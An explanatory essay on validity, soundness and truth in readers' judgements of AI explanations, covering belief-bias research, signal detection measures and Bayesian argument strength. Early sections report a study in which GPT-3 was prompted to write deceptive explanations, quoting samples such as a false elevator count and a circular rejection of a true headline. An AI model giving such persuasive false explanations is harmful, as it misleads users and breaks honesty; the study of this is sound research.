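# Logical validity and factual truth in readers' judgements of AI explanations

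## What makes an explanation valid, true or credible

AI systems often give reasons for their answers, as when a chatbot labels a news headline false and adds a sentence or two on why. A reader can ask whether the reason supports the label and whether the label is right, and the two answers can differ. Logicians have long called the first a question of validity and the second a question of truth. Studies of people reading AI explanations use both terms, though not always in the logician's sense, along with looser ones such as "credible".

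For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write reasons for and against a set of headlines and trivia statements. In one example, a fake headline said that Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. GPT-3 called this false "because" the 2009 prize had gone to Barack Obama, not Fauci.

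The verdict is that the headline is false, and the two premises for it are that Obama received the 2009 prize and that Fauci did not. The word "because" marks the inference, which is the step from the premises to the verdict. The premises and the verdict are all true, but the inference fails because the prize is awarded nearly every year, and the premises leave open whether Fauci received it in another year. Danry and colleagues therefore coded this explanation as honest and logically invalid.

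### Valid, sound and strong

An inference is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. Another item in the same study is the true statement that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. The explanation GPT-3 generated against it was that the building has only 44. That inference is valid, because the statement would be false if the building had only 44 elevators, but the premise is false.

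An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. "The black box in a plane is bright orange, so it is false that the black box is black" is sound. Sound arguments always have true conclusions, which is why *How to Think Critically* (Gibbons and Kingsbury, 2024) calls them very useful.

The way to show that an inference is invalid is to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *Philosophy 112*, a set of course notes, gives an example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true. But if some ducks were birds and others were mammals, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

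Most reasons that people give each other are not deductively valid, but that doesn't make them bad reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* describes an inductive argument as strong when its premises make the conclusion likely, and as cogent when its premises are also true. For example, most tall office buildings have fewer than 70 elevators, and the Empire State Building is a tall office building, so it probably has fewer than 70. Someone who knew nothing else about the building could reasonably conclude this, but they would be wrong. A further fact, such as the building's exceptional size, can weaken an inductive argument, whereas no further premise can make a valid argument invalid.

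Inductively strong explanations, which support a verdict without implying it, are hard to classify in any study that sorts explanations into only two categories. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the headline experiment, defines "logically valid" in two ways. Under the first definition, a valid explanation directly supports the AI's verdict. Under the second, the truth of a valid explanation necessarily implies the truth of the verdict, while in an invalid explanation the two are independent. An inductively strong explanation is valid under the first definition but fits neither category under the second. The 2024 list by Danry and colleagues codes some explanations of this kind as valid and others as invalid. GPT-3 objected to a headline about rats besieging a New York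 restaurant on the grounds that the story came from a British tabloid with unnamed sources and that no reliable outlet had reported it. That is at best inductive evidence, but it is coded "valid". For the statement that gin is typically an ingredient of a Long Island iced tea, the explanation that adding a shot of gin is common is coded "invalid".

### Eight combinations, one of them impossible

An explanation's premises can be all true or not, its inference valid or not, and its conclusion true or false, which gives eight combinations. The table shows each one using the elevator statement. The examples with 44 elevators and the Chrysler Building come from the study, and the others are invented.

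| Premises | Inference | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| all true | valid | right | "True. A correct count gives a number above 70." |
| all true | valid | wrong | impossible |
| all true | invalid | right | "True. It has more elevators than the Chrysler Building." |
| all true | invalid | wrong | "False. Most tall office buildings have fewer than 70." |
| at least one false | valid | right | "True. It has 500 elevators." |
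| at least one false | valid | wrong | "False. It has only 44 elevators." |
| at least one false | invalid | right | "True. It is the tallest building in the world." |
| at least one false | invalid | wrong | "False. It stands in Chicago." |

The row with true premises and a false conclusion is impossible for a valid inference. By definition, a valid inference rules out that combination in every possible situation, and the actual world is one of those situations. Gibbons and Kingsbury, in a textbook hosted by the CAUL OER Collective, add that this is the only row where truth values alone are enough to judge validity. An inference with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid, but every other combination can occur in both valid and invalid inferences.

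Four of the rows matter most to a reader who has no idea how many elevators there are. The correct count and the figure of 44 look alike to them, because each is a short claim about a number that would settle the question if true. The comparison with the Chrysler Building looks weaker, because a building with only 11 elevators has more than a neighbour with 10, yet the comparison's verdict is right. Readers who already believe the verdict may not notice this gap in the reasoning, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The remark about most office buildings is true and relevant but misleading. A reader who went by logic alone would therefore accept the figure of 44, which was given for the wrong verdict, and reject the Chrysler comparison, which was given for the right one.

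A valid inference cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so a valid explanation of a wrong verdict must contain at least one false premise. Checking the logic cannot expose that premise, because the inference is valid. Even a reader who learns from another source that the verdict is wrong can conclude only that some premise is false, and has to check the premises against the facts to find out which.

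In the extreme case, an explanation repeats its verdict as a premise. GPT-3 called a true headline, that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, false because the Florida House did not pass such a bill. The inference is valid because the premise and conclusion are the same, but checking it doesn't tell a reader whether the bill passed.

Checking facts alone misses some misleading explanations. If every premise is true, the fault must lie in the inference, and a reader who looks up each sentence will find nothing to correct.

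### Premises left unsaid

People leave out premises they expect the listener to know, so counting only the written sentences as premises, as we have done so far, works poorly for ordinary speech. Even "it has only 44 elevators, so it does not have more than 70" relies on the unstated premise that 44 is less than 70. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines validity by an argument's form, and on a strict reading of that definition, hardly any everyday explanation is valid as stated. The usual remedy, taught in Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, is to add the premise that would make the argument valid.

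The remedy works too well. Any argument at all becomes valid once someone adds the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". An analyst has to decide which additions are fair, and the classification depends on that decision. Go back to the explanation about Fauci and the 2009 prize:

- With nothing added, the inference is invalid.
- With the premise that nobody except the 2009 laureate has ever won the prize, the inference is valid and the argument is unsound, because that premise is absurd.
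- With the premise that Fauci did not win in any other year either, the argument is sound.

The same explanation can be read as making a bad inference or as relying on a false premise, so a count of "invalid" explanations depends partly on how the analyst tends to read them.

Danry and colleagues each separately broke the explanations down into premises, inferences and conclusions, using a method from the logician Alec Fisher, and discussed their disagreements. Some of the resulting codes are still hard to reconcile. GPT-3 rejected the claim that Monaco is the smallest country in the world because Vatican City has a population of only 1,000. To reach that verdict, a reader must also assume that Vatican City is a country, that Monaco has more people, and that "smallest" refers to population rather than area. The researchers coded this explanation as valid. They coded as invalid an explanation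 that rejected a fake headline about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantanamo Bay because the Biden administration has never conducted an execution there. That explanation requires only the assumption that a hanging at the prison would have been carried out by the Biden administration. Each code is defensible on its own, but it is harder to state a rule that produces both.

Readers also silently fill gaps in explanations. Someone who knows that Monaco has tens of thousands of inhabitants may never notice that the explanation left this out, while someone who doesn't may find the same explanation irrelevant. An analyst's judgement of whether an explanation is valid can therefore differ from a given reader's judgement of whether it is complete.

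### Faithful and plausible

An explanation's validity depends on its argument and its truth depends on the world, but researchers who study AI explanations more often ask about plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its answer. They warn against confusing the two, using the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound like something a person would write, but they may have nothing to do with how the model made those decisions.

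Faithfulness is independent of everything in the table above. A model might answer "true" to any trivia statement containing the words "more than", then print the correct elevator count as its reason. The argument would be sound, but the explanation would be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different route. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can also get an answer wrong and faithfully report the reasoning that led to it.

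A reader cannot tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe that process directly either, so they use indirect tests, such as removing the words that an explanation cites and seeing whether the answer changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions from different tests can disagree. The term "faithful" can also cause confusion, because *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination often uses it for a different property, which is whether text sticks to the user's input. Faithfulness is hardly at issue in the headline experiment, because the researchers fixed the verdict in advance and GPT-3 completed the sentence "This is FALSE because...", so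 the model made no decision of its own that the explanation could describe.

Plausibility also has competing definitions. The 2025 survey treats it as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the reasoning is valid. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it relative to the user's own understanding of how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that studies mostly measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with one written by a human. They object that ratings depend on the rater, since a layperson may find a diagnosis full of technical terms convincing where a doctor sees flawed reasoning.

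### What studies measure as credibility

"Credible" sounds close to "plausible", but experiments seldom measure it by asking whether an explanation is credible. The word can cover at least six measurements:

- how strongly the reader believes the claim after seeing the explanation
- how far that belief has moved since before
- how much the reader says they trust the system
- whether the reader agrees with the explanation when asked
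- whether the reader takes over the AI's answer as their own, or acts on it
- whether the reader spots an error that is there to find

Danry and colleagues used the first three. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise the rating, with the slider starting from their earlier answer. At the end, six questions about the AI's ability, benevolence and integrity measured trust. The published paper concludes that readers deem invalid explanations "less credible", but this conclusion is based on how much participants believed the headlines, because they did not rate the explanations.

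A reader can strongly believe a headline after reading an explanation that barely changed their belief. Suppose the AI calls a headline true, and one reader's rating goes from 2.0 to 3.0 while another's goes from 4.5 to 4.6. The explanation moved the first reader ten times as far, but the second still believes the headline more and could have moved up by at most half a point. A high rating also means that the reader went along with the AI only if the AI called the headline true; if the AI called it false, a high rating means that the reader did not. For one comparison, Danry and colleagues define change as the absolute difference between the two ratings. Taken literally, this definition counts a reader who moves away from the AI's verdict as just as persuaded as one who moves the same distance towards it.

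Trust is a judgement about the system, so a single trust score collected after 20 statements cannot show which explanation produced it. Readers can accept an explanation without believing it, for example when they have a deadline and no better answer. Their agreement is ambiguous unless the question specifies whether they are agreeing with the verdict or the reasons.

Error detection is the measure closest to what a logician means by evaluating an argument, and belief ratings can completely miss whether a reader has detected an error. A careful reader of the Chrysler comparison should reject the reason but still believe that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. On the belief slider, that reader looks the same as one who accepted the explanation.

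## How belief in a conclusion affects judgements of validity

Belief bias is the readiness to accept a poor argument for something one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1920s, mostly with syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories, such as police dogs, highly trained dogs and vicious animals. Because a syllogism's validity depends on its form, an experimenter can change the words to make the conclusion easy or hard to believe without changing the validity.

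Most later theories try to explain the results reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Some earlier studies had used badly worded problems or lacked statistical tests. Critics had also pointed out that people often take "all A are B" to mean that all B are A too, so an apparent effect of belief might come from misreading the premises. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the forms "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped.

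In their first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic each read four passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles. A passage about dogs included the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The students had to say whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. They were told to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

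Suppose that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. It doesn't follow that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, because every highly trained dog could be a police dog while the vicious police dogs are all poorly trained. It does follow that some police dogs are not highly trained, because the vicious ones cannot be. But people find this second conclusion much harder to believe than the first.

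Swapping terms in this way gives four kinds of problem, shown here with another of the study's topics:

- **Valid, believable:** No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- **Valid, unbelievable:** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.
- **Invalid, believable:** No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
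- **Invalid, unbelievable:** No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

The table gives the percentage of conclusions that people accepted as following from the premises. Textbooks usually quote the figures in the last row. They don't appear in the 1983 paper, but they match the average of its three experiments, weighted by the number of participants.

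| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Weighted average | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

The effect of logic is the average acceptance rate for valid conclusions minus the rate for invalid ones. On the weighted figures, this is 72.5 − 40.5, or 32 percentage points. The effect of belief is the same difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions, which is 80 − 33, or 47 points. Belief therefore affected people's judgements more than logic did, although they were instructed to judge only logic. This comparison depends on the materials, since easier syllogisms would probably have increased the effect of logic, and more absurd conclusions would probably have increased that of belief.

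The two effects also interact. Validity raised acceptance by 18 points when the conclusion was believable (89 − 71) and by 46 points when it was unbelievable (56 − 10), so the interaction is 28 points. Belief raised acceptance by 33 points for valid conclusions and 61 for invalid ones, which gives the same difference.

People answered correctly about nine times in ten when logic and belief led to the same answer, but just over four times in ten when the two conflicted, which is slightly worse than guessing.

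The later experiments ruled out some simple explanations of belief bias. In the second, the bias was about as strong among people who saw only the two premises, without the surrounding passage, and among people who did not have to explain their answers. In the third, people were told twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. The effect of belief remained large, though the interaction between belief and validity was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

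A reviewer of the paper pointed out that a valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise, so people who rejected the valid argument about cigarettes might have been objecting to the premise "no addictive things are cheap" and not to the conclusion. Evans and colleagues replied with recordings of participants thinking aloud. On valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, most people started from the conclusion or never mentioned the premises. Of those who worked from the premises to the conclusion, 70% accepted it. Objections to the premises may explain some of the rejections, but probably not most of them.

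### Why belief matters more for invalid arguments

Evans and colleagues considered several explanations for the interaction. In one, which later authors call selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion first, then accept the argument without checking it if they agree and examine the logic if they disagree. In its strict form, this account predicts that validity has no effect on whether people accept believable conclusions and a large effect on whether they accept unbelievable ones.

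The first experiment fits this prediction exactly, because people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid believable conclusions. The other two don't, since validity raised acceptance of believable conclusions by 20 and 24 points. A looser version is that people check believable conclusions less often than unbelievable ones. If they checked equally well each time, they would have to check believable conclusions only about 40% as often to produce the weighted figures (18 divided by 46). But the people who thought aloud mentioned a premise along with the conclusion for 53% of believable conclusions and 57% of unbelievable ones. People don't say everything they think, but the gap is so small that Evans and colleagues preferred other explanations.

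The misinterpreted necessity account places the effect of belief at a later stage, after people have reasoned from the premises. They may find that the conclusion must be true, that it cannot be true, or that it could be either true or false. In the last case the right answer is "invalid", but people may instead answer according to whether they believe the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe this account as one in which people misunderstand logical necessity. All the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were possible given the premises but not required by them.

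This account predicts that belief has a large effect on judgements of invalid arguments and none on judgements of valid ones, because people should accept a conclusion that follows from the premises whether or not they believe it. The larger effect on invalid arguments supports the account, as do the thinking-aloud records of people who worked from premises to conclusion. Their answers agreed with belief 54% of the time on invalid problems with believable conclusions, but only 30% of the time on valid problems with unbelievable ones. However, belief still had a 33-point effect on valid arguments, which is evidence against the strict version of the account.

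Evans and colleagues could not rule out a more mundane explanation, that their believable conclusions were more extreme than their unbelievable ones. On a seven-point scale, other students rated the believable conclusions close to the top, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. Belief may therefore have pushed people more strongly towards accepting conclusions than disbelief pushed them towards rejecting them.

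Mental-model theory gives a more detailed account of reasoning from the premises. According to the review in Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, the theory holds that people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. For the invalid argument about dogs, someone might picture vicious police dogs alongside well-trained guide dogs. In that situation, the conclusion that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs is true, and because it is also believable, the person stops there and answers "valid". If the conclusion were unbelievable, the person would look for other situations, such as one where every highly trained dog works for the police, and might find a counterexample.

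The extra search helps only with invalid arguments, because a valid argument has no counterexample to find. Mental-model theory therefore predicts the interaction, but on its own it again doesn't explain the effect of belief on valid arguments. Quayle and Ball (2000), in *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, propose a version based on a problem's demands on working memory, in which belief bias may come from a rule of thumb that people fall back on when the reasoning becomes too uncertain. Belief could then affect judgements of a valid argument too, if the argument is hard enough to follow.

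Dual-process theories distinguish a quick process based on belief from a slower one that analyses the argument. In one such theory, selective processing, people first judge whether the conclusion is believable. As Trippas and colleagues describe it, they then try to confirm a believable conclusion or refute an unbelievable one. The initial judgement can shift answers on all four kinds of problem, while the search for a refutation mainly improves answers on invalid problems with unbelievable conclusions. Together these predict a moderate effect of belief on valid arguments and a larger one on invalid arguments, as Evans and colleagues found. The theory fits this pattern partly because it lets belief act at two stages, so the acceptance rates alone are weak evidence for it.

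Theorists also disagree about whether the two processes run in sequence. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues that the processes run in parallel, based on how long people spend looking at parts of a problem. On this view, people become aware that logic and belief conflict, and resolving the conflict takes extra time.

An older theory, transitive-chain theory, predicts the opposite interaction. In this theory, people combine the premises into chains of relations between categories, and unbelievable material makes this harder. They should therefore be worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable. The 1983 figures seem to refute this prediction, but only if a difference between percentages is a good measure of how well people reason.

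### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Suppose two people judge whether the same arguments are valid. One accepts almost all of them and the other is strict, but they are equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Subtracting each person's acceptance rate for invalid arguments from their rate for valid ones can still make one of them look like the better reasoner.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. It assumes that every argument seems more or less strong to a person. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some invalid arguments seem at least as strong as some valid ones. The person answers "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes sensitivity as depending on how much the two kinds overlap,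 and response bias as depending on where the person sets the criterion.

A valid argument that a person accepts is a hit, and an invalid argument that the person accepts is a false alarm. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(93%) is about 1.5. A d′ of 0 means that a person cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The value of c is negative when a person is generally inclined to say "valid" and positive when they are inclined to say "invalid".

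Suppose a reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. Then d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and c is −½[0.5 + (−0.5)] = 0. When the conclusions are believable, the same reader accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. Then d′ is still 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, but c is −½[1.5 + 0.5] = −1. The reader distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases, but is more willing to say "valid" when the conclusions are believable.

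| | Hits | False alarms | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reader, believable | 93% | 69% | 24 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Imaginary reader, unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1983 average, believable | 89% | 71% | 18 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| 1983 average, unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 46 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

Subtracting percentages would give the imaginary reader an interaction of 14 points, in the same direction as the one Evans and colleagues found. This interaction comes entirely from the change in bias. As acceptance approaches 100%, the percentages can't differ as much, so the same sensitivity produces a smaller gap.

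The 1983 figures show a different pattern. The values of c show that people were much more willing to say "valid" when the conclusion was believable, but d′ also fell by more than half. Taken at face value, this means people judged the logic better when they disbelieved the conclusion.

But d′ calculated from group averages can mislead. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d′ of 1, but one has a strict criterion and the other a lenient one. Averaging their hit and false-alarm rates before calculating d′ gives only 0.76. If people's criteria varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, averaging would lower d′ more for the believable ones and create a difference that no individual shows. It is hard to rule this out with the 1983 data, because in the first two experiments each participant solved only one problem of each kind.

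### Does belief change sensitivity or only bias?

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that belief bias is only a response bias. Their argument starts with the assumption behind the usual calculation, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Suppose a person recognises whether an argument is valid with probability D, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability g. The hit rate is then D + (1 − D)g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − D)g, so the difference is D however often the person guesses "valid". If people judge arguments in this all-or-nothing way, the subtraction is correct, and people in the 1983 experiments recognised the logic 18% of the time for believable conclusions and 46% for unbelievable ones.

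If a person becomes more lenient without becoming better or worse at logic, a graph of their hits against their false alarms should be a straight line according to the all-or-nothing model and a curve according to signal detection theory. This graph is known as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. To plot it, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only very confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives one point on the graph, and including less confident ones gives further points.

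They found curves, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on a single curve, as expected if belief moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. They concluded that decades of research had mistaken a change in bias for a change in reasoning. Nearly every account of belief bias predicts a change in the quality of reasoning, so their result challenged almost all of them.

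The points can lie on one curve even when d′ differs, because d′ assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in apparent strength. Dube, Rotello and Heit used a model without that assumption. For the two pairs of averages from 1983 to lie on one curve, the apparent strength of valid arguments would have to vary about 1.7 times as much as that of invalid ones. Acceptance rates alone cannot show whether it did, so they wanted researchers to collect confidence ratings.

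Klauer and Kellen replied that the graph is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier research. They reanalysed the old and new data with an all-or-nothing model that Klauer and others had published in 2000. They reported that it fit the old data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and the new data somewhat better. They also found the new data consistent with misinterpreted necessity, and concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias. The researchers therefore disagree about how to measure reasoning as well as how belief affects it.

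Trippas and colleagues later combined the individual answers from 22 data sets, covering 993 people who had judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. Their statistical model allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies, which Dube, Rotello and Heit had averaged over. Sensitivity, on a measure similar to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. A difference very close to zero was about seven times as probable given the data as it had been under the model's starting assumptions. But each estimate was uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction, so a modest difference remains possible.

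The same analysis removed much of the reason for avoiding d′. The strength of valid arguments varied only 1.06 to 1.09 times as much as that of invalid ones, which is compatible with no difference. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately ignored the differences between people and between syllogisms, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, so averaging could have produced the unequal variation in earlier work. Even 1.21 is well below the 1.7 that would be needed to account for the 1983 averages. The meta-analysis thus supports Dube, Rotello and Heit on the typical effect of belief, but it makes their explanation harder to apply to the experiments that started the debate.

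The overall result may also hide differences between people. Trippas and colleagues had Cognitive Reflection Test scores for 182 participants in one large study in the collection. The test consists of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and the task is to work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. Many people answer 5 days, but each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, so the answer is 100 days.

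The 111 people who solved at least one of the problems had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55, a difference too small to mean much. Trippas and colleagues suggest that analytic people look for counterexamples to conclusions they doubt, as in mental-model theory, and that others may find unbelievable material harder to handle, as in transitive-chain theory. The first suggestion has better support.

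*The neural correlates of belief bias* describes an earlier study by Trippas and others that supports the same conclusion. In that study, believability consistently changed response bias, but it changed accuracy only under certain conditions, such as higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time. Under these conditions, a person could make an extra search for counterexamples and benefit from it.

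In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas and colleagues tested the claim another way, by showing people two syllogisms at once and asking which was valid. This removes response bias, because a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help people choose between the two. Belief bias disappeared in the first two experiments. In the third, people could see only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Belief can therefore affect the quality of reasoning, but a small change in how people are shown the arguments can determine whether it does.

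Even where only c changes, the change doesn't show how belief affected the judgement. A person might demand less of an argument with a believable conclusion, or the argument might seem stronger to them. If belief adds the same amount to the apparent strength of every argument, valid or invalid, the person gives the same answers as someone who lowers the criterion by that amount. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* points out that researchers rule out the second possibility by assumption when they fix the average strength of invalid arguments at zero for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. People who show "response bias" in these experiments may therefore sincerely find a bad argument convincing. This bias also need not be a fault outside the laboratory, where it may be sensible to consider a conclusion's plausibility.

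### When validity affects judgements of belief

In all these experiments, people judged validity, and the researchers tested whether belief interfered. In 2011 Handley, Newstead and Trippas reported the reverse effect. When they asked people only whether a conclusion was believable, its validity affected the answers, although the task gave people no reason to consider validity.

In the argument "If it is snowing, the air is hot. It is snowing. So the air is hot", the conclusion follows from the premises but is not believable. Someone asked whether the conclusion is believable can ignore the premises, since everyone knows that snow comes with cold air. But the argument's validity interferes with this judgement and makes it harder to answer "no".

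The result is hard to explain with dual-process theories in which people answer quickly from belief and reason logically later, if at all. On those theories, logical analysis should come too late to affect a quick judgement of whether a conclusion is believable. Some psychologists have therefore proposed that people have "logical intuitions", a fast and automatic sense of whether a simple conclusion follows.

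Later work by Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues attributes the interference to surface features that usually accompany validity. For example, two arguments might both start from "If it is snowing, the air is cold" and "The air is cold", with one concluding that it is snowing and the other that it is not. Neither conclusion follows, because air can be cold with or without snow. But the first argument looks more valid because its conclusion repeats part of the opening sentence, while the second argument's conclusion negates that part. The researchers found that invalid arguments that resembled valid ones in this way interfered with judgements of belief about as much as valid arguments did.

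People do seem to draw some inferences quickly and without being asked, but these inferences may follow an argument's wording more than its logic. If so, an AI system's verdict could gain some believability from premises that repeat its wording without supporting it. However, these experiments used short, artificial arguments, so they show only that the effect exists under those conditions, not how large it would be for a headline or a medical question.

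## When a conclusion's plausibility is evidence about the argument

In the experiments on belief bias, judging an argument by its conclusion was a mistake because participants had to assume the premises and decide only what followed from them. A person reading a chatbot's reasons for calling a headline false doesn't have to assume the premises. They want to know whether the headline is false, and they may already know something about the subject.

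The 1983 experiments also paired believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often with valid and invalid arguments, so believability carried no information about validity. Outside the laboratory, believable conclusions and valid arguments often occur together. If most people argue from true premises, a false conclusion is a sign of bad logic, because only an invalid argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

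### Rejecting a premise of a valid argument

Take the valid argument that the Empire State Building has only 44 elevators, so it does not have more than 70. The conclusion is true in every situation where the premise is true. It is also true in some situations where the premise is false, for instance if there are 50 elevators. So the conclusion has all the probability of the premise, and possibly some more:

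P(conclusion) = P(premises) + P(conclusion true, some premise false)

Here P(premises) is the probability that all the premises are true. Since the last term cannot be negative, P(premises) ≤ P(conclusion) for any valid argument.

A reader who gives the conclusion a 5% chance therefore cannot also give the premises 60%. The reader can raise the conclusion to 60%, lower the premises to 5%, or settle on a figure in between for both. All of these are coherent, and the argument is equally valid in each case, so the reader needs other evidence to choose. Someone who used to service the building's elevators and remembers at least 70 should reject the premise, but someone who only vaguely knows that skyscrapers have a lot of elevators should probably accept a figure from the building's own records.

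A reader who rejects a premise because the conclusion is unbelievable is reasoning well, and is relying on the argument's validity. If the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, doubting it would give the reader no such reason to doubt a premise. The reader makes a logical mistake only by also claiming that the conclusion doesn't follow.

A reader can find each of several premises likely and still doubt that they are all true. The chance that a valid argument's conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A reader who gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true must therefore have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 95 percentage points. If there is only one premise, the reader can think it at most 5% likely. With five premises, 19 points of doubt about each is enough, so the reader could think every premise 81% likely and still reject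 the conclusion. This is the extreme case, where no two premises are ever false together. If the five premises were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 35%, and the conclusion would have to be at least that likely. Even so, a reader can reasonably reject the conclusion of a long explanation without being able to identify a bad step.

### Strength as a likelihood ratio

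Most everyday explanations are not valid, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, put forward a Bayesian theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content. Bayesian theories treat beliefs as probabilities and use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change them. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

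posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the reader's belief in the conclusion before reading the reason, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the reason to be true if the conclusion is true, divided by the same probability if the conclusion is false. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) treats this ratio as a measure of relevance. A reason with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant because it is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false.

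For example, suppose someone argues that it must be snowing because the air is cold. If the air is always cold when it snows, and cold 20% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.2, which is 5. Learning that the air is cold therefore multiplies the odds of snow by 5. A listener who had put the chance of snow at 5% goes from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 5 to 19, or about 21%. A listener who started at 50% ends at about 83%, and one who started at 90% ends at about 98%.

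All three listeners gave the reason the same weight, but their beliefs rose by 16, 33 and 8 percentage points. How far a belief moves is therefore a poor measure of an argument's strength unless everyone starts with the same degree of belief. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by defining strength as the logarithm of the odds an argument would produce in someone who was undecided beforehand. On that measure, the snow argument scores 1.6 for everybody, and an argument against snow would have a negative score.

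The listener who ends at 21% still thinks it probably isn't snowing, and has made no mistake. A listener who stays at 5%, reasoning that snow is unlikely and so the argument must be poor, counts the prior twice, once as the starting point and again as a reason to ignore the evidence. The error is small for one argument but grows with more. Three independent reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, should take the listener from 5% to 87%, but a listener who dismisses each in turn stays at 5%.

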